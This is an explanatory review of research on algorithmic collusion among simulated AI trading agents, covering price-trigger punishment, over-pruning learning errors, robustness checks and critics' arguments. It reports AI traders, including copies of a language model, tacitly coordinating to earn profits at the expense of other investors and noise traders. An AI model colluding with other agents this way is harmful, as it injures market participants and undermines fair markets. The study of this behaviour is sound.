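# Does simulated collusion among AI traders survive competition, differences between traders and noise?

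## How simulated traders are said to collude, and what a robustness test asks

Economists use the term algorithmic collusion when computer programs that set prices or place orders, each working only for its own owner, end up sharing profits that competition should have removed. Nobody tells the programs to cooperate, and they exchange no messages. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) provide the main demonstration for financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They simulated a market in which the traders were programs that learn by trial and error, and found profits above the competitive level across a wide range of settings. It is a working paper, which Dou's page lists as under revision for the *American Economic Review* as of July 2025.

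The idea that simulated traders collude came from research on product markets. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) reported that simulated pricing programs learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercut them. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reran that pricing game and found the same behavior. When one program cut its price, the other responded one period later with a cut 1.3 times as large.

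Cooperation is harder in a securities market because traders cannot see each other's orders and prices move for reasons unrelated to their rivals. Researchers disagree about whether the simulated collusion would survive in a market with more traders, greater differences between them and more noise than the original experiments had.

### The trading game

The simulated market descends from a model that Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, devised to study how private information gets into prices. An informed trader knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to its value. Market makers set the price and trade with both, but they see only the sum of all orders. A large net purchase might reflect good news or might be chance, so they raise the price in proportion to it:

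price = average value + λ × total orders

The number λ is the price impact, the amount by which one more unit of buying pushes up the price.

Because of price impact, trading on information erodes its value. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than the market expects, and each unit ordered raises the price by $1. Leaving noise aside, an informed trader who buys 5 units makes $5 on each, or $25 in all. Buying 8 units makes only $2 on each, or $16, and buying 10 makes nothing. In Kyle's one-round version, the best order closes half the gap between price and value on average. The profit comes from the noise traders, whose random orders hide the informed trader's order. If they trade twice as much, the informed trader also trades twice as much and earns twice as much, while prices behave the same way.

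Kyle's model has one informed trader, who bears the full cost of moving the price. When two traders have the same news, each one's order also worsens the price for the other, and neither has a reason to take that loss into account. As a result, they trade more than would maximize their combined profit, and collusion in this setting means trading less on the news.

Dou and colleagues extended the game to several informed traders, whom they call informed speculators, who trade repeatedly. Each period brings a new short-lived asset, similar to an option about to expire. Every informed trader knows its value exactly and chooses an order without seeing the noise orders. The game also includes information-insensitive investors, who respond to the current price but not to news about value. They buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, and so absorb part of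 the informed traders' orders. The market maker balances keeping its own inventory small against keeping the price close to the true value. When information-insensitive investors are plentiful, the price depends mostly on how much they will absorb, and when they are scarce, it approaches Kyle's best estimate of value. In the simulations, the market maker estimates its pricing rule from data on the last 10,000 periods.

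### How the traders learn

The informed traders in the simulation use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes as the main building block of the programs that learned to play video games and Go. A Q-learner keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each possible order. Each cell holds a running estimate of the long-run payoff from placing that order in that situation. In the baseline experiment, a situation is the combination of last period's price, last period's value and the current value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values in each period and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 cells.

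Each period's experience changes a single cell, by this rule:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate available in the next situation)

The forgetting rate, α, is the weight on the latest experience. Dou and colleagues set it at 0.01, so if a cell holds 100 and the newest experience is worth 60, the estimate drops only to 99.6. A higher rate speeds up learning but makes the estimates depend more on recent luck. The discount factor, ρ, here 0.95, is the value of a unit of profit next period relative to one now.

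The discounted term makes punishment learnable. If a large order today leads to a price that rivals respond to by trading aggressively tomorrow, tomorrow's poor prospects lower the estimated value of today's order. A stateless learner's table has no rows for past prices or rivals' behaviour, so it cannot base its orders on what happened before and cannot punish anyone.

The trading programs have no model of the market and no information that rivals exist. A Q-learner that always picked its top-rated order would never find out how the others perform, so it explores by sometimes placing a random order. In these experiments, the exploration rate starts at 100% and decays exponentially, halving about every 14 million periods. A run ends when no trader's strategy has changed for one million consecutive periods, which is how Dou and colleagues define convergence. They repeated each experiment 1,000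 times because no general theorem predicts where several such learners will settle when each is part of the others' environment.

### Competition, cartel and the index between them

The traders' profits are compared with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the profit in the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where each trader maximises its own current profit given what the others do. The cartel benchmark is the profit when all informed traders act as one monopolist.

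In a market with two informed traders, a fixed price impact λ and no noise, we can choose units in which the squared gap between the asset's value and its average, divided by λ, equals 1. A trader that orders *x* while its rival orders *y* then earns (1 − *x* − *y*)*x*, so its best order is (1 − *y*)/2. When both order 1/3, each order is the best response to the other. A monopolist would order 1/2, or 1/4 each if split equally between the two traders.

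| | Order of each trader | Part of the gap that the price closes | Profit of each trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 (0.111) |
| Cartel | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 (0.125) |
| One trader breaks the cartel | 3/8 for the cheat, 1/4 for the other | 5/8 | 9/64 (0.141) for the cheat, 3/32 (0.094) for the other |

A trader that cheats on the cartel earns more for one round and leaves the trader that kept to it worse off than under open competition. Whether cheating is profitable over many rounds depends on how the injured trader responds. If it reverts to competition permanently, Tran and Yu calculate that the cartel holds for any discount factor above 0.529, far below the 0.95 used in the simulations. That calculation assumes that traders can observe cheating. In the trading game they see only a price, so they cannot distinguish a rival's extra order from a burst of noise trading.

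The collusion index places any observed profit between the two benchmarks:

index = (profit earned − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means competitive profits, and 1 means the profits of a perfect cartel. A high index can reflect only a small rise in profits, because the two levels can be close. In the two-trader example, a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do, so an index of 0.75 means profits about 9% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues report almost the same result with little noise and many information-insensitive investors. Their index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Each trader earned about 54 per period, while the formulas above, applied to their settings, give roughly 49 under competition and 55 under a cartel.

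The same index value can mean a different gain in profit in a different market. Tran and Yu note that with three traders, a cartel earns a third more than competing traders do, so an index of 0.75 means profits 25% above the competitive level. The gain from collusion is smaller if the market maker adjusts the price impact to how the traders behave, as in Kyle's original model. In that case, Tran and Yu's formulas imply that a cartel of two gains only about 6%.

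### Three questions that often run together

Someone who doubts that simulated collusion is robust may doubt that profits stay above the competitive benchmark, that punishment keeps them there, or that either would happen in a live market. Each of these doubts calls for different evidence.

The index measures how collusive profits are, provided that the experimenter recalculates both benchmarks whenever the market changes. In the example, a third trader cuts each trader's competitive profit from 1/9 to 1/16, so a fall in earnings after entry does not by itself show that collusion has ended. An index taken in a single market can also mislead. Tran and Yu had two copies of a small language model, Qwen3-8B, trade in Kyle's market at three levels of noise trading, and scored them on an index built from order sizes. The models placed nearly the same orders at each level, but the benchmarks changed.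 As a result, the index rose from −5.10 (far more aggressive than competition) when noise trading was thin to −1.16 at the middle level and +1.37 (beyond a perfect cartel) when it was heavy.

Measures of profit can't settle whether traders punish cheating, because punishment is a response to cheating, which rarely happens. Experimenters therefore force one trader to cheat, by ordering more than it would have chosen for one period, and watch how the other responds. When Tran and Yu tried this on Q-learners in Kyle's market, the rival did not react at all, and the cheating trader gained an extra 23% of one period's competitive profit. Yet the same traders' orders were 0.86 of the way from the competitive size to the cartel size, even though no threat of punishment was keeping them there.

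Dou and colleagues find some cases where price-trigger strategies punish cheating and others where there is no punishment and the profits come from a learning error. They count both as collusion. By their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition by trading less aggressively, and if each could gain for a period at the others' expense by trading more aggressively. Tran and Yu reserve the word for outcomes that punishment enforces, while Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to using it at all where there is no agreement. The cause matters more here than the word, because it determines what would make the profits disappear. Profits that depend on punishment would disappear if prices were no longer clear enough to reveal cheating, and profits that come from a learning error would disappear if the traders learned to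 correct it.

Neither side's simulations can show on their own whether AI traders collude in live markets. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues call the study qualitative and a proof of concept. Tran and Yu, who mostly fail to find punishment among traders, warn against reading their results as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe. Their market has no order book, no inventories and only one asset. Drawing conclusions about a real exchange from any such model requires further evidence about which systems firms run, how they train them and whom those systems trade against.

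### The conditions in dispute

A robustness test changes one feature of the baseline market and measures the results again, ideally both the profits and the response to forced cheating. In Dou and colleagues' baseline, two informed traders run the same algorithm with the same settings. Critics and defenders disagree about six changes to this baseline.

- The number of traders. Each additional trader is one more that can break ranks, and its share of the cartel's profit is smaller.
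- Entry. Profits above the competitive level should attract newcomers, who arrive without having learned to hold back.
- Noise. The baseline draws noise trading from a bell curve of constant size, independently each period. Real order flow need not behave so neatly, and noise affects both how well a price reveals cheating and how badly a learner misjudges its own orders.
- Differences between traders, whether in their algorithms, their settings or what they know.
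- Capable rivals. A Q-learner rates its own orders and nothing else. A trader with an opponent-aware strategy, one chosen with a model of how its rivals learn or respond, might exploit the learners' restraint.
- Learning time. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a finance workshop, summed up its subject as how the algorithms behave "once learning has stabilized". A real market may change, or a firm may run out of patience, long before that. The difficulty already exists in product markets, where *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) swaps Q-learning for a newer family of methods because Q-learners take so long to learn to collude.

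## The case that the result is robust

Dou and colleagues argue that learning traders can reach profits above the competitive level in two ways, through price-trigger strategies or through over-pruning, and that conditions that rule out price triggers tend to produce over-pruning. The case for robustness therefore does not require one kind of collusion to survive every change to the market. They make this argument most fully in the July 2025 version of their paper, NBER Working Paper 34054, but explain some steps at greater length in drafts from July 2024 and March 2025. Goldstein (2026) presented the same claim in slides for a European Central Bank forum.

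### The baseline market

Dou and colleagues start from the two identical Q-learners described earlier, which base their orders on the last price, the last value and the current value. They then vary two features of the market. The first is noise trading, which has a typical size of either 0.1 or 100 units per period. The second is the presence of information-insensitive investors, measured by how many more units they buy when the price falls by one. That number is 500 in the baseline and 5 when these investors are scarce. At 500, the formulas for competition and cartel put a trader's typical order at roughly 100 to 130 units, so low noise is about a thousandth of one trader's order and high noise is nearly as large as the order.

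The headline index of 0.75 means that the traders have moved only halfway from competition to cartel, because profits fall with the square of the distance from the cartel order. In the earlier two-trader example, they would order about 0.29 each, where competitors order 0.33 and cartel members order 0.25. At each value of the asset, the 15 order sizes on a trader's menu run only from slightly below the cartel order to slightly above the competitive one, so two traders who picked from it at random would also average 0.29, and they would score about 0.68.

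A high index alone is therefore weak evidence of collusion. Better evidence is how the traders respond when something disturbs the market, and what happens to their profits when they can no longer punish each other.

### How traders learn to punish when noise is low

Green and Porter introduced price-trigger strategies in 1984 for cartels that must infer cheating from prices. Members hold back as long as the price stays near the level they expect. When it moves too far, they compete fully for a while, then hold back again. In the trading game, the warning sign is a price too close to the asset's true value. For example, if the value is $12 above average, two cartel traders together push the price up by $6, while two competing traders push it up by $8.

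Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders can sustain such a scheme only if noise is low and information-insensitive investors are plentiful. Noise hides cheating. When information-insensitive investors are scarce, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's value from the orders it sees, so informed traders have to keep their orders small relative to the noise to protect their information. Even a little noise then dominates the price and hides cheating.

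A Q-learner's table has separate rows for periods after a modest price move and periods after a large one, so it can learn to place different orders in each case even though it cannot suspect anyone of cheating. In the March 2025 draft, Dou and his co-authors explain in three steps how this difference develops.

1. While the traders explore, both place orders at random. Aggressive trading pays better against a random rival. In the two-trader example, the competitive order of 1/3 earns 0.125 on average and the cartel order of 1/4 earns 0.115. Aggressive orders therefore get the top rating in every row, whatever the last price was.
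2. As exploration fades, both traders place their top-rated orders, and each now earns only 0.111. Their aggressive trading causes large price moves, so they keep landing in the rows for large moves. The estimates for aggressive orders in those rows decline toward what permanent competition is worth.
3. Occasionally an exploratory order leads to a modest price move. The traders still respond aggressively, which earns little and takes them back to the rows for large moves. The estimate for aggressive trading after a modest move therefore declines too, while the estimate for cautious trading hardly changes because the traders rarely try it. Eventually caution has the higher rating and both traders switch to it. Their caution keeps price moves modest and raises their profits, which raises its rating further.

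With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady profit is worth 20 times its one-period amount. In the two-trader example, the switch happens as the estimate for the aggressive order declines from about 2.5 toward 2.2, while the estimate for the cautious order stays near 2.5.

After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the top rating in the trained traders' tables. A large move therefore sets off a burst of aggressive trading, which works as a punishment even though neither trader knows it has a rival. Dou and colleagues describe their explanation as heuristic. It accounts well for why caution wins after modest moves, but less well for why aggression survives after large ones, since its estimates decline there too. The evidence that aggression survives comes from observing the trained traders' behavior.

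### Tests of the punishment

In one test, Dou and colleagues let the traders finish learning and then added an unexpected burst of noise trading that moved the price against them. A burst equal to 0.25% of a trader's average order caused no response on average. Bursts of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led to more aggressive trading in the next period, by similar amounts. We would expect this pattern from a trigger, with no response below some threshold and the same response to any burst above it. The test shows only that the threshold is somewhere between 0.25% and 2.5%, or between about three times and nearly 30 times the typical size of noise in this market.

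The aggressive trading continued in a weaker form for a second period. The traders remember only one period, but aggressive trading produces a large price move, which can set off another round.

The experimenters also forced one trader to cheat for one period. That trader earned more than usual and the other earned less. In the next period both traded equally aggressively, and both earned less than usual. The trader that cheated joins in the punishment because it observes the same price as its rival. Tran and Yu's Q-learners showed no such reaction, but they traded in Kyle's market, which has no information-insensitive investors. According to Dou and his co-authors' theory, price triggers should fail in such a market.

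Dou and colleagues calculated how rational traders following a price-trigger strategy would respond to the same price moves, and the results look much like the simulated responses. They had chosen three features of the theoretical strategy to fit the simulation: how far the price must move to trigger punishment, how likely punishment is and how long it can last. It is therefore unsurprising that average profit and the strength of the punishment match, and the similar pattern of responses across small and large bursts is better evidence.

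The fitted strategy also shows how a fairly mild punishment can deter cheating. In the units of the two-trader example, traders who collude halfway earn 0.1215 each per period, and the most profitable way to cheat adds 0.0039 for one period. Cheating triggers competition in the next period with a probability of 0.327, and if it does, competition continues for one more period with the same probability. The cheater's expected loss is 0.0042, which just outweighs the gain.

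The most direct test removes the means of punishment. Dou and colleagues removed last period's price from the information traders use to choose their orders, kept noise low and investors plentiful, and trained the traders again. The traders did not learn to punish, and the index dropped to zero. This also answers the worry about the menu of orders, because the traders learned to compete even though random picks from their menu would have scored about 0.68.

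Removing the price also shrinks each trader's table from 46,500 cells to 1,500, so the traders get about 31 times as much practice with each cell. The extra practice alone could conceivably push them toward competition. Replacing the price with a meaningless number would separate this explanation from the one based on punishment, because the table would stay the same size. The forced cheating supports the punishment explanation, because it shows traders using the price as that explanation requires.

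### How over-pruning works when noise is high

At the high noise setting, the trained traders do not respond to bursts of noise. When the experimenters force one trader to cheat, it gains and its rival loses, and in the next period both go back to their usual orders. Yet profits remain above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

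The cause is an asymmetry in how a Q-learner corrects its mistakes. Suppose, for example, that an asset is worth $12 more than the market expects and each unit ordered raises the price by $1. The rival orders 4 units. A trader who orders 4 units earns $16, and one who orders 3 units earns $15, so the aggressive order is slightly better. Now suppose that noise traders buy 10 units. This raises the price by another $10, and the aggressive order loses $24 instead of earning $16. If they had sold 10 units, it would have earned $56.

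This example uses a forgetting rate of 0.5 and ignores future profits to make the effect easy to see. The trader always picks the order with the higher estimate, and both estimates start out correct.

| | Estimate for 4 units | Estimate for 3 units | Next order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 15 | 4 units |
| After an unlucky burst of 10 units | −4 | 15 | 3 units |
| Four quiet periods later | −4 | 15 | 3 units |
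| After a lucky burst of 10 units instead | 36 | 15 | 4 units |
| Four quiet periods later | 17.25 | 15 | 4 units |

The lucky burst makes the trader overestimate the aggressive order by a lot, but the trader keeps placing it, so the estimate is soon corrected. After the unlucky burst, the trader stops placing the order, so the estimate stays too low unless exploration leads the trader to try it again. It would take five quiet retries to bring the estimate back above 15. If exploration has mostly ended by then, the trader permanently abandons its best order.

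The cautious order is less prone to this problem because it involves fewer units. The same run of bad luck would cut its estimate only to 0, which is still above −4, so the trader would keep using the order until the estimate recovered. The learner therefore acts as if it were averse to risk, although it has no preference for safety.

A trader who makes this mistake alone earns $15 instead of $16. But if its rival makes the same mistake, both order 3 units and each earns $18, more than if neither had made it.

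The noise in the simulation is large enough to cause such mistakes. When an asset is worth one standard deviation more than average, noise at the high setting typically moves a trader's profit by about 29 in either direction, while the best and worst available orders differ by only about 6 in average profit.

The results at still higher noise count against another explanation suggested by that comparison, that traders who can barely tell their orders apart might choose almost at random. Random choices from this menu already score 0.68. When Dou and colleagues raised the noise to 250, each trader earned about 54.5 per period, an index of about 0.92. Random choice would give about 53, so the traders must have leaned toward caution.

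An experience-based equilibrium is easier to satisfy than the usual kind because traders have to be right only about the results of what they regularly do. Dou and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists at every level of noise, with any number of information-insensitive investors, and for any degree of restraint from a perfect cartel up to, but not including, competition. The proof therefore shows that over-pruned trading can last, but only the simulations can show whether traders will end up there and how much they will hold back.

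As noise increases, more of the AI traders' profit comes from noise traders and less from information-insensitive investors. At low noise, each AI trader earns about 54 per period and the investors lose about 108. At high noise, each AI trader still earns about 54, but the investors lose 88 and the noise traders lose 20. With noise at 250, the investors gain 16 and the noise traders lose 125.

Dou and colleagues also found over-pruning where information-insensitive investors were scarce, at both low and high noise, and forced cheating again drew no response. They present this setting as close to Kyle's market, but by their own pricing formula the best estimate of the asset's value still gets only 0.4% of the weight when the investors' number is 5. The larger change is that the traders' orders shrink about a hundredfold, to roughly one unit, so "low" noise is now about a tenth of an order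 instead of a thousandth. This makes the experiment closer to another test of noise than to a test of Kyle's pricing. Tran and Yu provide better evidence on Kyle's pricing, since their Q-learners held back without punishment under it.

### The authors' own checks

Dou and colleagues made many smaller changes to the baseline. For most results, the main text gives only the direction, and the details are in an online appendix.

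| What they changed | What stayed the same | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, from 0.05 to 0.95 | The market and the learning settings | At low noise, the index rises with the discount factor. At high noise, it hardly changes. |
| Forgetting rate and the speed at which exploration fades | The market | Profits stay above competition over a broad range of values. |
| Traders learn their own forgetting rate | All traders still use Q-learning | Traders may settle together on less accurate learning. |
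| Market maker uses Q-learning | The informed traders' algorithm | The results hold. |
| Market maker uses data from more than 10,000 periods | The way it estimates prices | The results do not change. |
| Traders also look up past order flows, or a longer history of prices and values | Q-learning | Price-trigger collusion becomes stronger and profits rise. |
| Starting estimates in the traders' tables | The learning rule | Little effect. |
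| One trader's learned strategy, by a small amount | The rival's strategy | No small change is worth making. |

They also varied the number of traders from two to nine and gave traders unequal forgetting rates.

Varying the discount factor is the most revealing check because it should affect the two mechanisms differently. Punishment comes later than the gain from cheating, so it should not deter a trader who cares little about the future. Over-pruning does not rely on punishment, so patience should not matter. The simulation results match both predictions, which is good evidence that Dou and colleagues have identified two separate causes. The results also show that collusion at low noise is not robust to impatience. Dou and colleagues justify their high baseline discount factor of 0.95 by the short time between trades in high-frequency markets.

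The forgetting rate matters most for over-pruning. In the made-up example, with a rate of 0.5, one unlucky burst made the trader abandon the aggressive order. At the baseline rate of 0.01, the same burst would lower the order's estimate only from 16 to 15.6, and the trader would keep placing it. Only a run of bad luck or a far larger burst would make the trader stop. Dou and colleagues report that profits at high noise rise with the forgetting rate, and that a rate close enough to zero leads traders to learn aggressive orders. Over-pruning therefore comes from learning from limited experience, and a designer could remove it by lowering the forgetting rate far enough, but traders would then need many more periods to learn.

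At low noise in the March 2025 draft, more exploration produces high collusive profits only if it comes with a lower forgetting rate. Dou and colleagues say that their results hold for any learning settings in a reasonable range, which they define as one that lets the traders learn well enough. This loose definition makes the claim harder to test than a fixed range of numbers would.

Over-pruning may persist even when traders can choose how accurately they learn. Dou and colleagues test this in an experiment where each trader learns on two levels, with the upper level choosing the forgetting rate and the lower level trading with it. The traders may all settle on less accurate learning, although any one of them could earn more by lowering its forgetting rate while the others kept theirs. Dou and colleagues argue that one firm's upgrade would force the others to follow, and that the resulting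 race would leave all of them with minimal profits.

This shows why firms would be better off if nobody upgraded, but each firm still has a reason to upgrade first. Their restraint depends on the upper level of learning also producing collusion, so the experiment leaves open whether collusion at that level is robust. The experiment also lets firms choose only a forgetting rate, while a real firm could switch to a different method.

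The results with longer memory support the three economists' view that they made collusion difficult on purpose. A trader that looks up only one past price has little information, and the traders colluded more when they had more. Goldstein also describes a follow-up study by the same economists, in which the learners plan ahead. They learned to buy aggressively together, which created a price bubble, and then to coordinate their selling. If that finding holds up, more capable learners can still coordinate, though their shared strategy may be quite different from restraint.

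The check for small changes in strategy shows that the low-noise outcome is close to a Nash equilibrium, since a trader gains nothing by slightly adjusting its learned strategy. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome falls short of the stricter standard in their theory, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires traders to respond as well as possible even in situations that rarely arise. The check also does not rule out gains from a completely different strategy.

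### When one mechanism gives way to the other

The strongest form of the claim concerns rising noise. The average index stays above zero at every noise level Dou and colleagues tried. At the lowest levels, nearly all sessions end in price-trigger collusion. As noise rises, more sessions end in over-pruning instead, until nearly all do.

The same noise that ends punishment also creates the learning error that replaces it as the source of collusion. Traders can detect cheating from prices only if noise is low, but low noise also lets them learn what each order is really worth. When noise makes prices useless for detecting cheating, it also makes profits an unreliable guide to which orders are best. Showing that punishment breaks down in a noisy market is therefore not enough to refute the result.

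Dou and colleagues therefore warn regulators that limiting how complex trading algorithms can be, or how much they can remember, might prevent price-trigger collusion but make over-pruning worse.

Their own test with the last price removed is an exception. It took away the traders' memory of prices while noise stayed low, and over-pruning did not replace punishment, so the traders competed. When noise makes punishment fail, over-pruning replaces it because noise also causes the learning error. In a market with little noise, a rule that kept traders from using past prices could end the collusion altogether.

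## The case that it is a product of the laboratory

Critics of the simulations argue that the high profits depend on conditions that are rare in real markets, that they result from poor learning, or that "collusion" is a loaded name for ordinary trading. Most of these arguments are stronger against over-pruning than against the price-trigger collusion that appears at low noise.

### Dealers who cannot see their rivals

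The main challenge from within finance concerns dealers in over-the-counter markets, where customers ask dealers for quotes directly instead of trading on an exchange. *AI-driven liquidity provision in OTC financial markets* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2022) examines whether learning programs could set a dealer's spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells. A wider spread earns more on each trade but loses customers to cheaper rivals. The dealer does not see its competitors' quotes, and it usually does not know how many competitors it has or how much customers want to trade.

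Because dealers see so little, the four economists used multi-armed bandit algorithms, which are stateless learners: they estimate the payoff of each action and ignore the situation. When one dealer learned and the rest of the market stayed fixed, every algorithm found the best spread, though quite inefficiently compared with a method that started from a model of the market.

They then let several dealers learn at once. One class of algorithm never produced collusive spreads. Another did in certain circumstances, but small changes to the set-up eliminated the effect, and a modest number of competitors largely or entirely removed it. The economists judged such cases "exceedingly unlikely to occur in practice".

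Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, writes that the dealers seemed to settle on wide spreads only if they used the same algorithm and started at the same time, that they took very long to do so, and that prices became fully competitive with five or more dealers.

The number of dealers matters so much because undercutting is more profitable when there are more of them. Dealers who all quote the same wide spread share the customers, but a dealer who quotes a slightly narrower spread can take every customer. Undercutting therefore nearly doubles a dealer's profit when there are two dealers and multiplies it by almost five when there are five. Learning to quote wide is also harder in a larger group. If each rival independently quotes wide half the time, a dealer who quotes wide avoids being undercut half the time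 with one rival, but only one time in 16 with four.

Informed traders gain less than dealers do from breaking a cartel, because ordering more worsens the price for rivals but doesn't take away their trades. In the simplified trading game described earlier, a trader who breaks a cartel of two earns 12.5% more for one round, and a trader who breaks a cartel of five earns 80% more. A return to competition among dealers is therefore only indirect evidence about informed traders.

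It also does not test price triggers, since a bandit algorithm cannot react to the last price. The dealers' behavior is consistent with Dou and colleagues' finding that, at low noise, their own traders competed when they had no access to past prices.

Even for dealers, the evidence is mixed. Han (2022), in *Cooperation between Independent Market Makers*, found that wide spreads can be the most likely outcome even when the narrowest spread is the only Nash equilibrium, and that they can persist when more dealers are added. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, found tacit collusion among market-making algorithms in another setting. Two of the three also worked on the skeptical study. Pastushkov reports noncompetitive pricing in a market of 100 learning traders.

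### High profits from poor learning

Programs can earn high profits without having learned to cooperate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the original pricing experiment, report in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023) that pricing programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design or could not be an equilibrium. They call this spurious collusion, and they focus on how, and how much, the programs explore.

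Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied a setting closer to trading. A few programs bought and sold a storable good, as the operator of a large battery does with electricity. The programs had only past prices and their own payoffs as information, and their decisions quickly came to look collusive. Abada and Lambin suggest that the cause could be imperfect exploration rather than sophistication.

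A small game shows how this can happen. Two traders each choose between caution and aggression. If both are cautious, each earns 0.9, and if both are aggressive, each earns 0.4. If only one is aggressive, it earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Aggression earns a trader more whatever the other does, so competitors would both choose it, although each would earn more if both were cautious. Economists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

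Suppose both traders are Q-learners with a forgetting rate of 0.01 who ignore past moves and future profits. At first both choose at random, so aggression earns 0.7 on average and caution earns 0.45. As exploration fades, both pick aggression and each earns only 0.4. Their estimates of what aggression earns fall slowly, and after about 180 rounds they drop below the 0.45 estimate for caution.

If one trader switches to caution alone, it earns nothing and soon switches back. But both have had nearly the same experience, so they may switch together. Each then earns 0.9, and its estimate for caution rises. A trader that tried aggression alone would earn 1, but its estimate for aggression is stuck near 0.45, and each try closes only 1% of the remaining gap between that estimate and 1. Lifting the estimate above 0.9 would take about 170 such tries. If exploration has nearly ended, the traders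 never make those tries, and they stay cautious even though neither would punish the other for cheating.

Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, analyze two Q-learners in this kind of game and argue that better algorithms may reduce the problem. Chang (2025), who also co-wrote the dealer study, reports in a doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Collusion: Theory & Practice*, that more thorough exploration led to more competitive outcomes.

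In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) worked out which bandit algorithms end up cooperating in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithms have no model of a rival, so they cannot threaten one. Whether they cooperate depends on how much randomness they use.

| How both traders explore | Do they cooperate in the long run? | Why, in the example above |
|---|---|---|
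| At random, at a constant rate | Never | Each keeps trying aggression while the other is cautious, and learns that it pays 1 instead of 0.9. |
| At random, but less and less | Sometimes | Exploration may fade before either has learned this. |
| By a fixed formula without randomness | Always | Identical traders always make the same choice, so they only ever see payoffs of 0.9 and 0.4. |

Douglas and his co-authors explain all three results by synchronicity, their term for how often the rival takes the same action in the same round. In the example, caution looks better than aggression once the rival matches each action more than two-thirds of the time. This matching can happen by chance, so the same pair of algorithms may cooperate in one run and compete in the next.

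The upper confidence bound rule is a common type of formula without randomness. It adds a bonus to the average payoff of actions it has rarely tried, then picks the action with the highest total. Making the two traders break ties differently may not stop them from cooperating. All 100 of Pastushkov's traders use a rule of this type, so their restraint may come from the choice of algorithm and show little about large markets in general.

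Firms also have a reason to avoid the algorithms that never cooperate. A program that explores at a constant rate keeps wasting rounds on actions that have already proved bad. The alternatives, which can end in cooperation, do better in the long run in an environment that does not react to the firm. The Q-learners in the trading game explore less and less, so by analogy with these results they could end in cooperation or not.

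In both synchronicity and over-pruning, traders fail to learn what aggression is worth, but noise affects the two differently. Over-pruning needs noise to produce the unlucky losses. Synchronicity arises most easily without noise, because random payoffs give the two traders different experiences. Douglas and colleagues note that an earlier result on upper confidence bound rules was sensitive to noise for this kind of learner. The trading game is a partial exception, since both traders pay the same price, so one burst of noise can turn both against aggressive orders at the same time.

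If high profits come from a learning error, better learning should remove them. One remedy is for the trader to update its estimates for orders it did not place. In the earlier example of an asset worth $12 more than expected, a trader that orders 3 units and knows the price impact can work out that 4 units would have earned $16 instead of $15. It can then correct its estimate for the aggressive order without placing it.

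Asker and co-authors, whose work Chang summarizes, tested this kind of learning on pricing programs. Programs without memory learned competitive prices when they could work out what other prices would have earned, and set high prices when they could not. Programs that remembered one period set prices above the competitive level in both cases, but the prices were much lower when they had the extra information. Poor learning therefore explained the high prices set by programs without memory, but only partly explained those set by programs with memory.

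For over-pruning, the critics and Dou and colleagues largely agree that the cause is a learning error. They disagree about whether such an error should be called collusion and whether it would last in a market where firms can improve their programs.

### Whether the punishment is genuine

The low-noise result is harder to explain as poor learning. If inertia alone kept the traders cautious, they should have kept their profits even without a memory of past prices. In the simplified trading game, the estimate for the competitive order sinks below the one for the cartel order with or without that memory, so traders who lacked it could still have become cautious. Yet they ended up competing, presumably because they still explored enough to discover that aggressive trading was profitable.

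The critics' theory makes one weakness of that test more serious. Removing the price also gave the traders far more practice with each cell of their tables. If collusion comes from too little exploration, that extra practice should make them compete.

The apparent punishment in the forced-cheating tests could also be a leftover from training. Chang describes work by Lambin in which programs experimenting at the same time produced both the high prices and the apparent punishment. Something similar could happen in the trading game. The high ratings that aggressive orders earned during random play may survive in the rows for large price moves, because cautious traders rarely visit those rows. A forced cheat sends both traders there, and they trade aggressively.

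A leftover response can still sustain collusion if it makes cheating unprofitable. The earlier finding that collusive profits at low noise rise with the traders' patience suggests that it does.

Epivent and Lambin's experiments, which Chang also summarizes, suggest that a burst of aggression after forced cheating may not be a defence of collusion. When the menu of prices available to pricing programs was shifted, the programs could settle below the competitive price. A forced price change still set off a price war, even though the programs had no collusive profits to protect. The menu in the trading game stops slightly above the competitive order, so traders have almost no room to settle on anything more aggressive. A longer menu would show whether they still hold back, and whether forced cheating provokes the same response when they aren't colluding.

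Yang asked whether the programs have learned the principles of collusion, even if their behavior matches the theory. He found the match mysterious because a Q-learner has no model of its opponent. However, the trading programs do observe the last price, so they can react to a rival without modeling it.

Chang's thesis offers the best theoretical reason to think such learning is possible. It contains a proof that players can learn strategies in which punishment supports cooperation, provided that they have enough memory, are patient enough and rarely make mistakes. The threat of punishment is credible because carrying it out is close to each player's best choice. The proof covers competition in quantities with linear demand, and the simplified trading game has the same form.

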